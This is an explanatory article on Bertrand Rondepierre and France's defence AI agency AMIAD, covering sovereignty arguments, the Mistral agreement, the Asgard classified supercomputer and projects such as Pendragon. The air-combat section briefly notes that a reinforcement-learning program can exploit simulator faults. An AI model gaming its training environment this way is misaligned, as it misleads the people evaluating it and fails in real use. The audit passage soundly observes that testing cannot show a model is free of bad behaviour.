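# Bertrand Rondepierre on French AI strategy and sovereign military AI

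## Rondepierre's career and the creation of the defence AI agency

Bertrand Rondepierre is a French engineer and the first director of AMIAD, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense, which develops artificial intelligence (AI) for the French armed forces. The defence ministry hired him from Google in February 2024 to set up the agency. He had earlier worked for the ministry's arms procurement agency and taken part in the Villani mission, whose 2018 report contributed to France's first national AI strategy. He argues publicly that a state needs its own engineers to build and inspect military AI, because a state that can only buy such systems depends on their sellers.

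France has nuclear weapons and builds its own combat aircraft and submarines, but much of modern AI comes from American companies, and a lot of military data is too secret to leave the defence ministry.

### Training and Artemis IA

Rondepierre graduated from the École polytechnique, an engineering school with military status, from Télécom Paris, and from the ENS Paris-Saclay, where he took a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning. This account comes from the ministry's profile of him, which AASSDN, an association of veterans of the French special services, republished as *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense* (2026). According to ActuIA, a French news site on AI, he entered Polytechnique in 2010. After his studies, he started work at the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), which buys and develops France's weapons.

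Artemis IA, a programme to give the ministry the means to store and process data in bulk, including the computing hardware, dates from this period. Rondepierre says he conceived it in 2015, which would put it at the very start of his career. The programme became an embarrassment, and it came up when Rondepierre appeared before the National Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025. The left-wing deputy Édouard Bénard noted that the ministry had entrusted it to the contractors Thales and Atos, and that an announcement in 2022 had led to no concrete results. He asked whether the delay pointed to a structural difficulty with AI projects in France.

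Rondepierre replied that he pleaded guilty, but according to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), he attributed the trouble to technology and surroundings that were not mature enough in 2015, and said that he and his colleagues were probably right a little too early. That may well explain a slow start, but it does less to explain why a deputy could still ask for results ten years later. On the structural question, he said only that one can always query the money and the speed, then pointed to a chatbot that the ministry had since put into service. He added that daily execution had become one of his priorities at AMIAD, and that carrying a project from decision to implementation takes a lot of energy.

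### The Villani mission

Rondepierre was a member of the mission that prepared a national strategy for AI, led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. The English edition of Villani's report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, lists six members besides Villani. Four came from the French Digital Council and one from Inria, the national computing research institute. Rondepierre, the only member whose listed employer was a defence body, appears as "Engineer for the French defense procurement agency", meaning the DGA. ActuIA calls him the mission's rapporteur, the person who drafts and presents a report, but the list gives that title only to Anne-Charlotte Cornut, as her post at the French Digital Council.

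*The Report in 10 Pages*, the official summary of the Villani team's report, recommends that France concentrate on four strategic sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. Rondepierre told the deputies that he had contributed to the defence part. According to *Villani's Report* (2018), an analysis by the Paris think tank IRIS, that chapter set out a framework for the changes French defence would have to make to adopt AI, based on a prediction that the state would need to master the technology.

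In 2025, Rondepierre credited the report mainly with raising awareness. He recalled that when he looked for work in industry after training in AI, he was told the subject was not a key one. After 2018, he said, public and private decision-makers understood what was at stake, and funding followed, much of it for research institutes.

The defence ministry's own first strategy came eighteen months later, under the minister Florence Parly. The Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019) set the rule that the ministry would rely largely on open-source algorithms, and would invest more in designing its own systems the more specifically military the use or the data became. The civilian market already served tasks such as accounting and personnel management, where the ministry's needs resembled those of any large company, but civilian firms did not develop processing for infrared images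 or for radar and sonar data. The ministry also acknowledged that AI coped poorly with unfamiliar surroundings, sometimes made gross errors, and remained mostly confined to simple or non-critical tasks.

### From Google to the ministry

After the Villani mission, Rondepierre joined Google, where, by the ministry's account, he held management posts at Google Research and then at Google Brain, one of the company's main AI laboratories. He ran research projects in generative AI and took part in the merger of Google Brain with DeepMind, Google's London-based laboratory. He was working for the merged organisation, Google DeepMind, when the ministry recruited him. He has cited his return as evidence of a wider movement, telling deputies that a number of engineers were coming back from big technology companies to work on what he called missions of sovereignty.

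He returned because of the ministerial strategy, which the defence minister, Sébastien Lecornu, presented in March 2024. It aimed to make France first in Europe in military AI and one of the top three countries in the world. Its first concrete measure was to create AMIAD. Rondepierre started on 1 February 2024, before the strategy was public, and the agency was established on 1 May.

Rondepierre says France needed a new agency, despite the ministry's 2019 AI strategy, because it had enough ideas but too few finished products. When he took up his post, the ministry already had about 400 use cases for AI but lacked a way of getting them into production for soldiers in the field. The ministry describes the same task as turning experiments into robust systems in service with the forces. Rondepierre did not tell the committee how many of the 400 had got that far, so his diagnosis is hard to check.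 The ministry's profile still gave the figure of 400 in March 2026, so it is best taken as a measure of the starting point rather than of progress since.

### What AMIAD does

AMIAD reports directly to the minister. It was built from existing ministry teams, including some fifty experts who moved across from September 2024 onwards. By January 2025 it had 105 staff, with a target of 300 by the end of 2026. Its management and technical staff work at Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany, on the site of the DGA's centre for information technology and cybersecurity. A smaller research branch at Palaiseau, on the École polytechnique campus south of Paris, does more fundamental work and publishes scientific papers.

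Rondepierre told the committee that the agency builds some systems itself, has partners build others, and builds jointly with partners when the data is too secret to simply hand the work over. Building systems itself is new for the ministry, which for decades had tended to contract such work out. He argued that digital technology forces the ministry to change, because competence in AI requires people who can make AI products. He also said that the agency was designed from the outset to accept risk, and that he took responsibility for the mistakes that would result.

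He sorts the uses of AI into three classes:

- **Support AI** serves the ministry as an organisation like any other, in personnel management, health, finance and infrastructure.
- **Operations AI** helps commanders and their staffs to analyse and plan. It covers intelligence, satellite images, cybersecurity and logistics.
- **Embedded AI** runs in real time inside weapons, vehicles and sensors. His examples were missiles and the electronics of aircraft.

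The French name he used for operations AI, "IA en temps réfléchi", means roughly "AI in time for reflection" and points to the basis of the scheme, which is whether someone has time to check the AI's output. A staff officer can doubt an analysis and check it, but the software in a missile has to work without waiting for anyone to do so. The distinction is less clear than the names suggest, because the ministry's profile puts help with *rapid* decisions under operations AI, and faster decisions leave less time for reflection.

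### The DGA and the money

According to the ministry's profile, AMIAD supervises and coordinates all defence AI projects, but Rondepierre described a more modest role to the committee. Frank Giletti, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement national, asked him about an autonomous combat drone for which the 2025 budget bill allowed 700 million euros in new commitments. Rondepierre answered that this programme, like many others, remained with the DGA, which ran it through its usual channels. He said he was not in charge of all of them and sometimes met reluctance. A few minutes earlier, the committee's chairman, Jean-Michel Jacques, had warned him to expect disputes over areas of responsibility.

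AMIAD handles ministry-wide matters, such as infrastructure, security accreditation and information systems, along with problems the services find too hard to solve alone. It sets priorities in consultation with the armed forces, the DGA and the ministry's administrative arm. Rondepierre called this a balancing act that was working well for the moment.

Two of the three budget figures in circulation cover AI across the ministry, and the third covers only the agency. The 2 billion euros that deputies cited is the total for the ministerial strategy from 2024 to 2030. Rondepierre spoke of 1.8 billion euros that the minister had announced, in connection with AI funding in the military programming law, which plans French defence spending over the same years. Nobody at the hearing explained the gap between these two figures. ActuIA gives the agency's own budget as 300 million euros, without stating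 a period.

The 300 million euros may be a yearly share of the whole ministry's AI money. This is a guess based on the arithmetic, since 300 million a year makes 1.8 billion over six years and 2.1 billion over seven. If it is right, AMIAD controls less than 300 million a year, because Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry had chosen not to transfer all of the 1.8 billion to the agency. His testimony establishes that AMIAD does not control the full amount of either larger sum.

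Because the DGA controls the big programmes, AMIAD also depends on its contracts to get software into submarines and aircraft. Rondepierre explained that adding a new algorithm requires the AI company, the large contractor that knows the vessel or aircraft, and the state to work together. The state has to write its orders differently, so that equipment has room for software from somebody other than its manufacturer. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026) reported on 2 November that the DGA had begun a sweeping review of its contract clauses to make suppliers adopt open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD.

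### AMIAD's place in the ministry in late 2026

Rondepierre still appears to be AMIAD's director. La Lettre's *Otan : Paris obtient les soutiens de Londres et Berlin* (2026), published on 22 October, gives him that title and describes his efforts, with France's military representative to NATO, to win allied support for an international defence AI centre in Rennes. The ministry announced the centre on 12 November. It will work on shared methods for evaluating military AI but will not build systems for the forces, a job that remains with AMIAD, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l'IA de défense* (2026).

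The agency's own independence is less settled. On 1 September 2025 the ministry merged three of its digital bodies into a Commissariat au numérique de défense under the minister's direct authority. According to the Ministère des Armées' press release *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025), AMIAD would join it in 2026. Rondepierre had been more cautious that January. He told deputies that AMIAD would join eventually, once it had grown to full size, and that one could start to think about a possible convergence from the end of 2026.

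He had reason to welcome the move, because AMIAD was handling its own hosting and infrastructure, and a digital operator that took over this work would leave it free to build applications. The deputy Anne Le Hénanff wondered how much autonomy the agency would keep. Rondepierre expected to go on reporting to the minister, but it is unclear whether he can do so from inside an organisation that has its own commissioner. In mid-November 2026 Le Monde Informatique still described AMIAD as the ministry's AI agency and did not mention the commissariat, and the ministry had not publicly announced that the merger had gone ahead.

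Rondepierre has set out his views most fully in the Assemblée nationale hearing of January 2025. He also gave an interview to the Ministère des Armées, which posted it in English in September 2025. His answers probably date from early 2024, because he speaks of AMIAD's creation as still to come.

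## What he means by sovereignty in military AI

Rondepierre defines sovereignty by what a country's engineers can do. In the Ministère des Armées interview *Bertrand Rondepierre*, he said that sovereignty "implies mastery of the technologies, through people who also know how to develop ...". He called it unrealistic to want to produce everything at home. He said France should start by mastering existing technologies, so that the ministry could do the work itself if France lost access to some of them.

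On this definition, France could use an American model and still be sovereign, as long as the ministry employed people who could replace the model. Buying only French products would not make it sovereign if nobody in the ministry understood how they worked.

It is less clear how much those people would need to be able to replace. "Doing the work" might mean adapting an existing language model to military documents, which a small team can manage, or training a new one from scratch, which takes far more people, data and computing power. Rondepierre accepted that sovereignty comes in degrees and said the ministry's plan was achievable, but he did not say which degree it was aiming for. He sounded more ambitious before the defence committee in January 2025, where he described being able to act alone as a first objective and said that for now the ministry had to rely on technologies that foreign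 private companies control.

### Why the ministry should employ its own engineers

His argument starts from the risk of losing access to AI models. As an example, he told the deputies that companies might stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The harm would probably be gradual, because the ministry could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but it would miss new versions, and old models soon fall behind. A service that runs on the supplier's own computers is riskier, because the supplier can switch it off the same day.

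He adds that secrecy limits what an outside company can do with the ministry's data. Thales (2026), in a paper on reconciling sovereignty with exports, argues that suppliers and the armed forces have to work closely together because AI depends on good training data and the armed forces hold most of the operational data. Thales sells to the ministry and would benefit from better access. Employing its own engineers solves only part of the ministry's problem. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Rondepierre said that intelligence, tactical and logistics data were kept in separate compartments with different classifications, under habits of secrecy that come from locking paper documents in safes. He called finding ways to bring this data together his main challenge for 2025.

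He also argues that some uses of AI must stay in the hands of the state, and he gave nuclear deterrence as the ultimate example. He did not tell the public hearing what AI does or might do there. He concludes from all this that the ministry has to bring expertise back in-house. He called this "ré-internalisation" and also "ré-arsenalisation", which recalls the state arsenals that once built France's warships and guns.

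Secrecy and deterrence support this conclusion less well than they seem to. ArianeGroup and Naval Group already build France's nuclear missiles and submarines, so the state can keep control of a very secret technology while companies do much of the work. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, puts more weight on such companies, arguing that large French contractors like Thales, Dassault Aviation and Safran can offer a secure setting for training sensitive models without foreign providers.

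A better reason for hiring engineers is that a buyer who cannot build a system is poorly equipped to judge one. Rondepierre comes close to saying this when he argues that only people who can make AI products are competent in AI. This reason would apply even if no foreign company ever withdrew anything.

When the ministry uses outside tools, Rondepierre said, it audits them for security and for alignment, which broadly means whether a system behaves as the people responsible for it intend. He wants to know precisely what is inside them, and he thinks doing this work in-house strengthens sovereignty. In *IA et souveraineté européenne*, a written question to the government, the deputy Marietta Karamanli warned that several European cybersecurity projects rely on models from outside Europe that no European authority audits or controls.

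"Precisely" is too strong, though, because engineers cannot work out a large model's behaviour from its billions of numerical settings the way they can from ordinary program code. They can test for bad behaviour and find some of it, but they cannot show that none is left. Rondepierre did not tell the committee what the tests consist of, or whether any product had failed them.

### When AMIAD buys, and the case of Mistral AI

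Rondepierre told the deputies that he was not competing with private companies. Before deciding that AMIAD should build a system itself, he looks for a supplier at the right level, at the right price and on the right timescale. If one meets all three conditions, he sees no reason to ask his own teams to develop a product.

Buying is therefore the normal choice and building is the fallback, which is a little surprising given the argument for in-house expertise. Taken literally, the test would let him buy everything from a foreign company that was good, cheap and quick, leaving his engineers little practice in the work they are supposed to be able to take over. He presumably means it to apply only where secrecy and state control allow a purchase, but he did not say so.

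When Rondepierre explained his choice of Mistral AI, a Paris company that makes language models, he said its critical attraction was that it had both French roots and internationally recognised skills.

On 4 March 2025 Rondepierre signed a partnership protocol with Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist and co-founder. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the protocol covered research on subjects such as robotics and models that run on board equipment, as well as turning some products into industrial versions for the forces. The ministry then awarded Mistral a framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* says the agreement runs for three years from December 2025 and that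 the ministry did not disclose its value.

Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the agreement lets the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service use Mistral's models and software. AMIAD oversees the agreement. Mistral said it would adapt models to defence data and that its products would run on France's own infrastructure. The ministry also gets access to the company's scientists and engineers, according to DefenseMirror's *Mistral AI Wins French Defence Deal to Deploy Advanced AI Systems* (2026).

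Rondepierre had described the exchange to the deputies a year earlier. The ministry gets Mistral's know-how. Mistral can tell other customers that the armed forces trust it, and it gains experience with material that few of its clients handle, such as satellite pictures and hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. He also said he did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because drawing AI companies too far into defence would divert them from their original business and be good for nobody. He did not elaborate, but the ministry has an obvious interest in Mistral keeping its civilian customers, who help pay for the general models the ministry wants to use.

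Mistral has so far remained mostly civilian. Defence brought in between 10 and 15 percent of its revenue in May 2026, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). But the company was then announcing a new focus on defence, alongside industrial customers such as Airbus and BMW, so the share may well grow. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told AFP that choices about how customers deploy and use its technology "are not our business". This is reassuring for a ministry that worries about losing access, because a supplier that does not judge how its customers use its technology is unlikely to withdraw over a particular use.

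Those uses already go beyond office work. Army Recognition had expected the army to begin with tasks such as summarising reports and translating manuals. By late October 2026, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026), an interview with AMIAD's Alain Droniou for the news site Numerama, listed drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running a robotic unit called Pendragon.

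The agreement helps make France sovereign in Rondepierre's sense, because a model on French machines keeps working if relations with the supplier break down, and the data stays under French control. But the ministry would still need Mistral for new versions, and it has few alternatives if the company fails or changes hands. Isabelle Rauch, who chaired a hearing of Mistral by a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence, observed that all its main competitors were from outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*. If Mistral were no longer available, AMIAD's engineers would have to take over its models or the ministry would have to buy from abroad.

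The ministry also buys AI from its traditional contractors. *Airbus's AI Contract with the French Military* (Kozlowskyj, 2025) reports that on 10 December 2025 the DGA announced a contract worth up to 50 million euros with Airbus Defence and Space. Airbus is to integrate AI into weapons and into information, communication and cybersecurity systems. Because Airbus does the integration, AMIAD's skills matter to this contract only if the DGA draws on them.

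### Finding the people

If sovereignty consists of people who can do the work, recruitment is the best measure of how much the ministry has. In January 2025, AMIAD had 105 staff, and contracts in preparation would bring that to 115. Rondepierre was pleased to have hired fifty to sixty experts within a few months. The target for the end of 2026 is 300 experts, which a brochure from the Ministère des Armées divides into 250 for the technical branch and 50 for research. Rondepierre told the deputies that the agency would have done a good part of its job if these experts could deliver in 2026 what the private sector does.

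Three quarters of the posts are technical. About a tenth, or some thirty, are to go to military personnel, and he wants them to come from operational jobs rather than computing. They spend two or three years at the agency and then return to the forces, where some will later make decisions about AI.

He cannot match private salaries, and he told the committee that doing so would not be desirable. But he said the pay scales of the state's digital directorate gave him enough room that he had not lost any hires over salary. He also relies on experiences that companies do not offer. Some of his experts, for example, had gone to sea on the *Forbin*, a navy frigate. The number of applicants after the minister announced the agency astonished him, and he had barely needed to advertise. He thinks that the engineers returning from big technology companies are probably responding to the political situation,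 and that they want to give a few years of their lives to their country.

Rondepierre expects many of his recruits to stay only a few years. He said he had assumed from the start that a lot of them would leave for large companies in the sector, and he sees this movement as healthy for French and European AI. It may be good for the country, but the ministry loses expertise when the people who have it leave. One advertisement, the Ministère des Armées' *Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation F/H*, offered a permanent post at Bruz from February 2026 to a specialist in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, with zero to five years of experience. A single notice proves little, but an agency that trains beginners and then loses them would have to keep rebuilding its expertise.

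No official headcount later than January 2025 appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether AMIAD will reach 300 on time. In an undated job notice, still online in July 2026, the Ministère des Armées promised more than 300 staff "by 2027". That could be the same deadline in different words, or the target may have slipped.

### Choosing whom to depend on

General Luzeaux preferred to speak of choosing dependencies rather than of sovereignty when he appeared before the digital dependence inquiry at the Assemblée nationale in March 2026. He said the most important thing was for France to be able to choose its dependencies and respond to them instead of merely suffering them. The inquiry published its report that July.

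This standard is less demanding than Rondepierre's. A ministry could meet it with a second supplier, a stock of spare parts or a contract that is easy to leave, without being able to build a replacement. It also works better for things France cannot make at all, such as the Nvidia chips its AI runs on. In practice, Rondepierre cannot apply his own standard to everything. The two men may not disagree much, since Rondepierre never wanted to make everything in France, and a ministry needs people who understand AI to choose its suppliers well.

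France still lacks a public list of the dependencies it accepts. At a hearing on military dependencies held by the Assemblée nationale's defence committee in the 2025–2026 session, a speaker argued that no country can be self-sufficient, not even the United States, and that France should decide which segments must be absolutely sovereign and where it consents to depend on others. Rondepierre has named deterrence as one area that must stay with the state, but he has been much less specific about what can be left to others.

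The government moved towards this way of thinking on 19 June 2026, when the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, opened a new AMIAD building at Bruz and declared defence AI an essential security interest. The Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026) states that the ministry must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems, and must control the dependencies it accepts. Vautrin said the decision put AI on the same level as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography.

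In practice, the decision changes how the ministry buys. European law normally requires public bodies to open their larger contracts to competition, but it allows exceptions for security. The ministry did not name the provision it relied on, but the wording suggests Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which, as an opinion article in Defence24 explains, lets states protect national security interests in defence procurement. According to the ministry, it is hard to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers under ordinary procedures. Vautrin expected the change to cut some purchases from months to weeks and make it easier to bring in start-ups. AMIAD is responsible for carrying out the decision, with new purchasing arrangements that the ministry promised for the following months.

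How much the exception changes will depend on what counts as defence AI. The ministry defines it as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force. That clearly covers software in a missile but would seem to exclude a chatbot for office staff. Intelligence analysis is harder to place, although Vautrin listed intelligence among the fields that would benefit. The exception also leaves the ministry with fewer competing bids to compare on price and quality, so it has to rely more on its own experts to judge an offer. This need for in-house expertise is a stronger case for Rondepierre's engineers than the one he made in 2025.

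### The European dimension

Rondepierre told the deputies that he was not consulted on European defence policy, but that in his opinion defence AI will necessarily have a European dimension, at least on the industrial side. His reason was that AI companies are sometimes French, more often European and more often still international. He also called interoperability, the ability of allied systems to work together, an unavoidable constraint.

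His argument for French sovereignty gives France's neighbours an equally good reason not to depend on France. France is promoting Arcadia, software that uses AI to combine battlefield data into a single picture, as an alternative to the Maven system that NATO bought from the American company Palantir in 2025. The chief of the defence staff said that France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal government notes, obtained by Politico, in which German officials worry that adopting Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. They also do not want it to undermine Germany's own efforts to build such a platform.

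By Rondepierre's definition, Germany could use Arcadia and stay sovereign if it had engineers who could take over the system. France would probably have to share much of how the software works, which is more than countries usually offer buyers of their military technology.

The planned international centre in Rennes is meant for shared testing, which requires less of both sides because it could let one country trust another's systems without having built them. Le Monde Informatique reported in November 2026 that the centre would open in summer 2027 and have at least 34 staff, 17 of them French. Six allied countries had shown interest but none had formally committed, and France hoped to settle the commitments at a meeting in March 2027.

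## The classified supercomputer and the military uses of AI

AMIAD's engineers need a computer on which they are allowed to use classified data. Companies usually train large AI models in shared data centres that customers reach over the internet, and the ministry cannot put classified data there. In his interview with the Ministère des Armées, Rondepierre said that his teams worked every day with large amounts of data, often highly sensitive. At the time, the ministry had no machine both powerful enough to process this data and secure enough to hold it.

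The problem is worst for data that has no civilian equivalent. According to a job notice from the Ministère des Armées, AMIAD's foundation model team works with text and code, electromagnetic signals, speech, underwater sound, and ordinary, infrared and radar images. A recording of a foreign submarine, for example, reveals both what the submarine sounds like and how well the French navy can hear it. Models can also retain traces of their training data, so a model trained on secrets may have to stay on secure machines too.

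### Asgard

Sébastien Lecornu, then the defence minister, announced the supercomputer in June 2024 at Eurosatory, an arms fair near Paris. According to C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024), he promised computing time to other ministries and French defence companies, but declined to state the supercomputer's capacity.

That October, the ministry awarded the contract to Orange, the French telecoms group, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American computer maker. According to the press release (Ministère des Armées, 2024), the machine would be housed at Mont-Valérien, a fort in Suresnes, just west of Paris. It would have no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it.

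Asgard opened on 4 September 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). The claim in that title covers only classified machines, and it is hard to check because governments seldom publish what those machines can do. Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) explain in *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report for the French Senate, that Asgard can handle data up to the level "Secret Spécial France", a marking for secrets that France does not share with foreigners.

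By June 2026 the ministry was using Asgard to train models on its classified data, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026). The ministry did not name the models there or say how much computing time defence companies had received. An analyst's article, Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard*, makes plausible guesses about likely uses: target recognition, electronic warfare and predictive maintenance.

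The job notice describes Asgard as "1024 Nvidia DGX B200", which could mean 1,024 processors or 8,192. The B200 is a processor, but a DGX B200 is a server that normally contains eight of them. The smaller number is much more likely, because 1,024 servers would have cost hundreds of millions of euros, a large part of the ministry's AI budget up to 2030.

### How long it takes to train a model

In January 2025, Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee that retraining a large language model for defence in a more or less reasonable time would take the entire "current" computer. Asgard was still seven months from delivery, so he may have meant a smaller machine that the ministry bought in 2024 for development work. A rough calculation suggests that his remark applies to Asgard too.

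**Illustration.** Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion tokens therefore needs

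6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second for the kind of arithmetic commonly used in training. If Asgard has 1,024 of these processors and they achieve 40 percent of that speed, the machine performs about 9.2 × 10^17 useful operations a second. Training would then take about 11 days, or less than two days with 8,192 processors.

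No other team could use Asgard during those eleven days, and engineers usually need several attempts. Many developers also use far more text. With 15 trillion tokens, the same model would occupy the machine for about 80 days.

Adapting a model someone else has trained takes far less computation. By the same formula, Asgard could train a model of this size on 10 billion tokens of military text in a little over an hour. It is therefore well suited to adapting models such as Mistral AI's. If France lost access to outside models, AMIAD could use Asgard to train a mid-sized replacement, but probably not one that matched the best commercial models, whose developers have much larger machines.

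### Obsolescence and Nvidia

Rondepierre warned the deputies that the machine the ministry was buying would be obsolete within a few years, and that they should treat computing power as an ongoing expense. Repeating the calculation above with older processors shows how quickly this happens. With 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 processors, the generation before the B200, Asgard would manage about 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second, and the 11-day job would take 24 days.

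The ministry will probably have to turn to Nvidia again when it replaces Asgard. Rondepierre said that the company has a near-monopoly on the graphics processors that AI runs on, and that the ministry has to buy them through its partners. He said the matter was far beyond him and that officials at the finance ministry and the Élysée were discussing it at the highest level. If a French or European company offered an alternative, AMIAD would still have to work out how to use it, because the software and the processors are so closely tied.

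The ministry has started to look for an alternative to American processors. When it awarded the Asgard contract, it announced an industrial plan for defence supercomputers, which the DGA leads with AMIAD, the foreign intelligence service and the military branch of the Atomic Energy Commission. The options included research on future computer designs, a shared research chair and support for innovation. None of these would produce a French processor soon. Nvidia cannot switch Asgard off remotely, since the machine is not connected to the internet, but a ban on American exports could deprive France of spare parts and the next machine.

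### Getting data to the machine

A secure computer is of little use if the data stays where the forces recorded it. Rondepierre told the deputies that connecting the ministry's separate data stores, his main task for 2025, conflicted with the principles of both security and information system design. He said that questions about working habits, risk and perhaps regulation would follow the technical solutions.

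The ministry was still far from solving the problem in March 2026, when AMIAD's representatives told the senators that data collection still relied largely on manual procedures. Staff often moved data on physical media, and sometimes had to travel to a unit or company to fetch it. Le Gleut and colleagues also found that units training drone pilots often erased the flight data and images once they were no longer needed for the exercise.

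Rondepierre had promised only to propose solutions in 2025, not to have them working everywhere by the end of the year. But the agency depends on the habits of units it does not command, and a faster computer does not change those habits.

### The chatbot, the anti-drone gun and influence campaigns

The most finished product Rondepierre described is the ministry's chatbot, Génial. AMIAD built it with the ministry's administrative arm, and the ministry planned to open it to all its staff by the end of 2024. Like ChatGPT, it responds to questions and requests with text. Rondepierre said a chatbot was not an end in itself, but he was pleased that every department had worked together to deliver it. He gave no figures for how many people used it or how much time it saved. Génial came out well before Asgard, which shows that some useful military AI does not need a classified supercomputer.

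As an example of a weapon, Rondepierre described a gun that helps its operator aim at drones. The army showed it in an exercise on the Larzac plateau in southern France, and he said the chiefs of staff seemed rather satisfied. This was probably Proteus, a 20 mm cannon on a truck, which the army's technical section is developing with AMIAD's help. Its software processes sensor data, tracks several drones at once and helps the operator aim. The army already uses a first version of Proteus, but the version with AI was still due "soon" when the senators reported in July 2026, a year and a half after Rondepierre spoke.

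AMIAD also makes tools that the military's cyber defence command uses to detect foreign influence campaigns. The software analyses suspect material, including fake pictures, videos and soundtracks, and picks out what is likely to belong to a campaign. Rondepierre said that generative AI lets a few people produce such material very quickly and in bulk, so defenders have to automate detection as well. Some of these tools had been in operational use since 2024.

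He added that spotting fakes was not enough, and that AMIAD was building systems that could design a response and achieve an operational effect. He would not give details in public. A "response" could mean anything from publishing a correction to running its own campaign, and these raise very different questions. He also gave no error rates, which matter because a detector that often mistakes genuine posts for foreign propaganda could lead the military to act against ordinary citizens.

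### Air combat in simulation

AMIAD's work on air combat was at a much earlier stage. Rondepierre wants to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and learns which actions score well. He compared this to programs that learned the board game Go. For air combat, the program trains in simulated fights, so it can lose thousands of them without anyone getting hurt. It receives the state of the fight and outputs commands for flying the aircraft and operating its weapons.

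He told the deputies that AMIAD would first test the algorithms in the air force's training simulators, which it was still arranging to use. It would consider how to put them in a real aircraft only once they worked there. He had asked French companies with demonstrators whether they could fly them soon, but had run into established practices, some of which he thought legitimate. He declined to give a date.

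The caution is reasonable, because a program can learn to exploit faults in its simulator. A manoeuvre that wins every simulated fight may fail in the air if the simulator models the aircraft or the weather slightly wrong.

ASDNews' *Collaboration between AMIAD and Dassault Aviation*, a company press release, reports that Rondepierre and Dassault's head of engineering, Pascale Lohat, signed a memorandum of understanding at the Paris Air Show on 18 June 2025. AMIAD and Dassault, which makes France's main fighter, the Rafale, agreed to start research and development on several uses of AI in air combat. They announced no budget, timetable or aircraft.

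France's planned stealth combat drone might one day use this work, but the senators say a lack of funds has delayed the drone. They urged the government to start work immediately on drones that fly alongside piloted fighters, a field in which they consider the United States and China the most advanced.

### Pendragon

Pendragon is AMIAD's most ambitious project. Its goal is to create the army's first robotic combat unit by 2027, with flying drones and ground robots that work together. AMIAD runs the project jointly with the army's Future Combat Command. AMIAD also integrates the whole system, a job that usually goes to a large contractor.

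A commander gives the unit an objective. The software combines the objective with data from the machines' sensors, plans how to achieve it, directs the machines and revises the plan as the situation changes. AMIAD told the senators that the AI would eventually propose tactics unlike anything in current army doctrine. Such tactics could be valuable, but officers will find them harder to judge because they will have no experience with them.

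The project started without the detailed specification that normally precedes a French weapons programme. The ministry set a military goal and left companies and laboratories to propose ways of reaching it, but kept control of the overall design and the most critical functions. The project fits Rondepierre's argument for in-house engineers better than the agency's other work does, because the state is assembling the system itself.

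Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV to build its first AI-led combat* (2026) reports that a new phase of trials began on 14 January 2026 at Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, the army's officer academy in Brittany. For the minister's visit to Bruz that June, AMIAD prepared demonstrations of automated identification and firing, pursuit of a flying drone, and detection of drones by sound. It planned to hold them in an enclosure where it can fly drones safely, rather than in battlefield conditions.

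Sources differ on the size of the unit. The senators describe an experiment with about twenty machines, while the ministry speaks of 75 "eventually". The twenty are probably a first stage, although neither explains how the numbers relate.

### Working under jamming and with little energy

Rondepierre's main lesson from Ukraine is that AI has to work when communications fail. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link to its pilot and block the satellite signals it uses to locate itself. He told the deputies that jamming in Ukraine was almost permanent, and concluded that everything France flies will need some autonomy. In his interview, he gave the example of a drone that uses AI to reach its target whatever the environment.

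Some of the methods already exist. A drone can work out its position by comparing camera images with known terrain, and Pendragon is meant to test this kind of navigation. Software can also guide a munition through the last part of its approach. Both methods depend on the camera, so smoke, darkness or a landscape changed by shelling could make them fail. A drone that nobody can reach by radio also raises the question of who authorises it to fire.

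Energy is another constraint. Rondepierre told the deputies that it is not necessarily plentiful in a theatre of operations, and that AMIAD tries to do as well as possible with as little as possible. Engineers can train a large model on Asgard, but a drone has to run it on a small computer that shares a battery with the motors. The senators add that such computers are hard to cool. Engineers therefore have to shrink the model, which usually reduces its accuracy.

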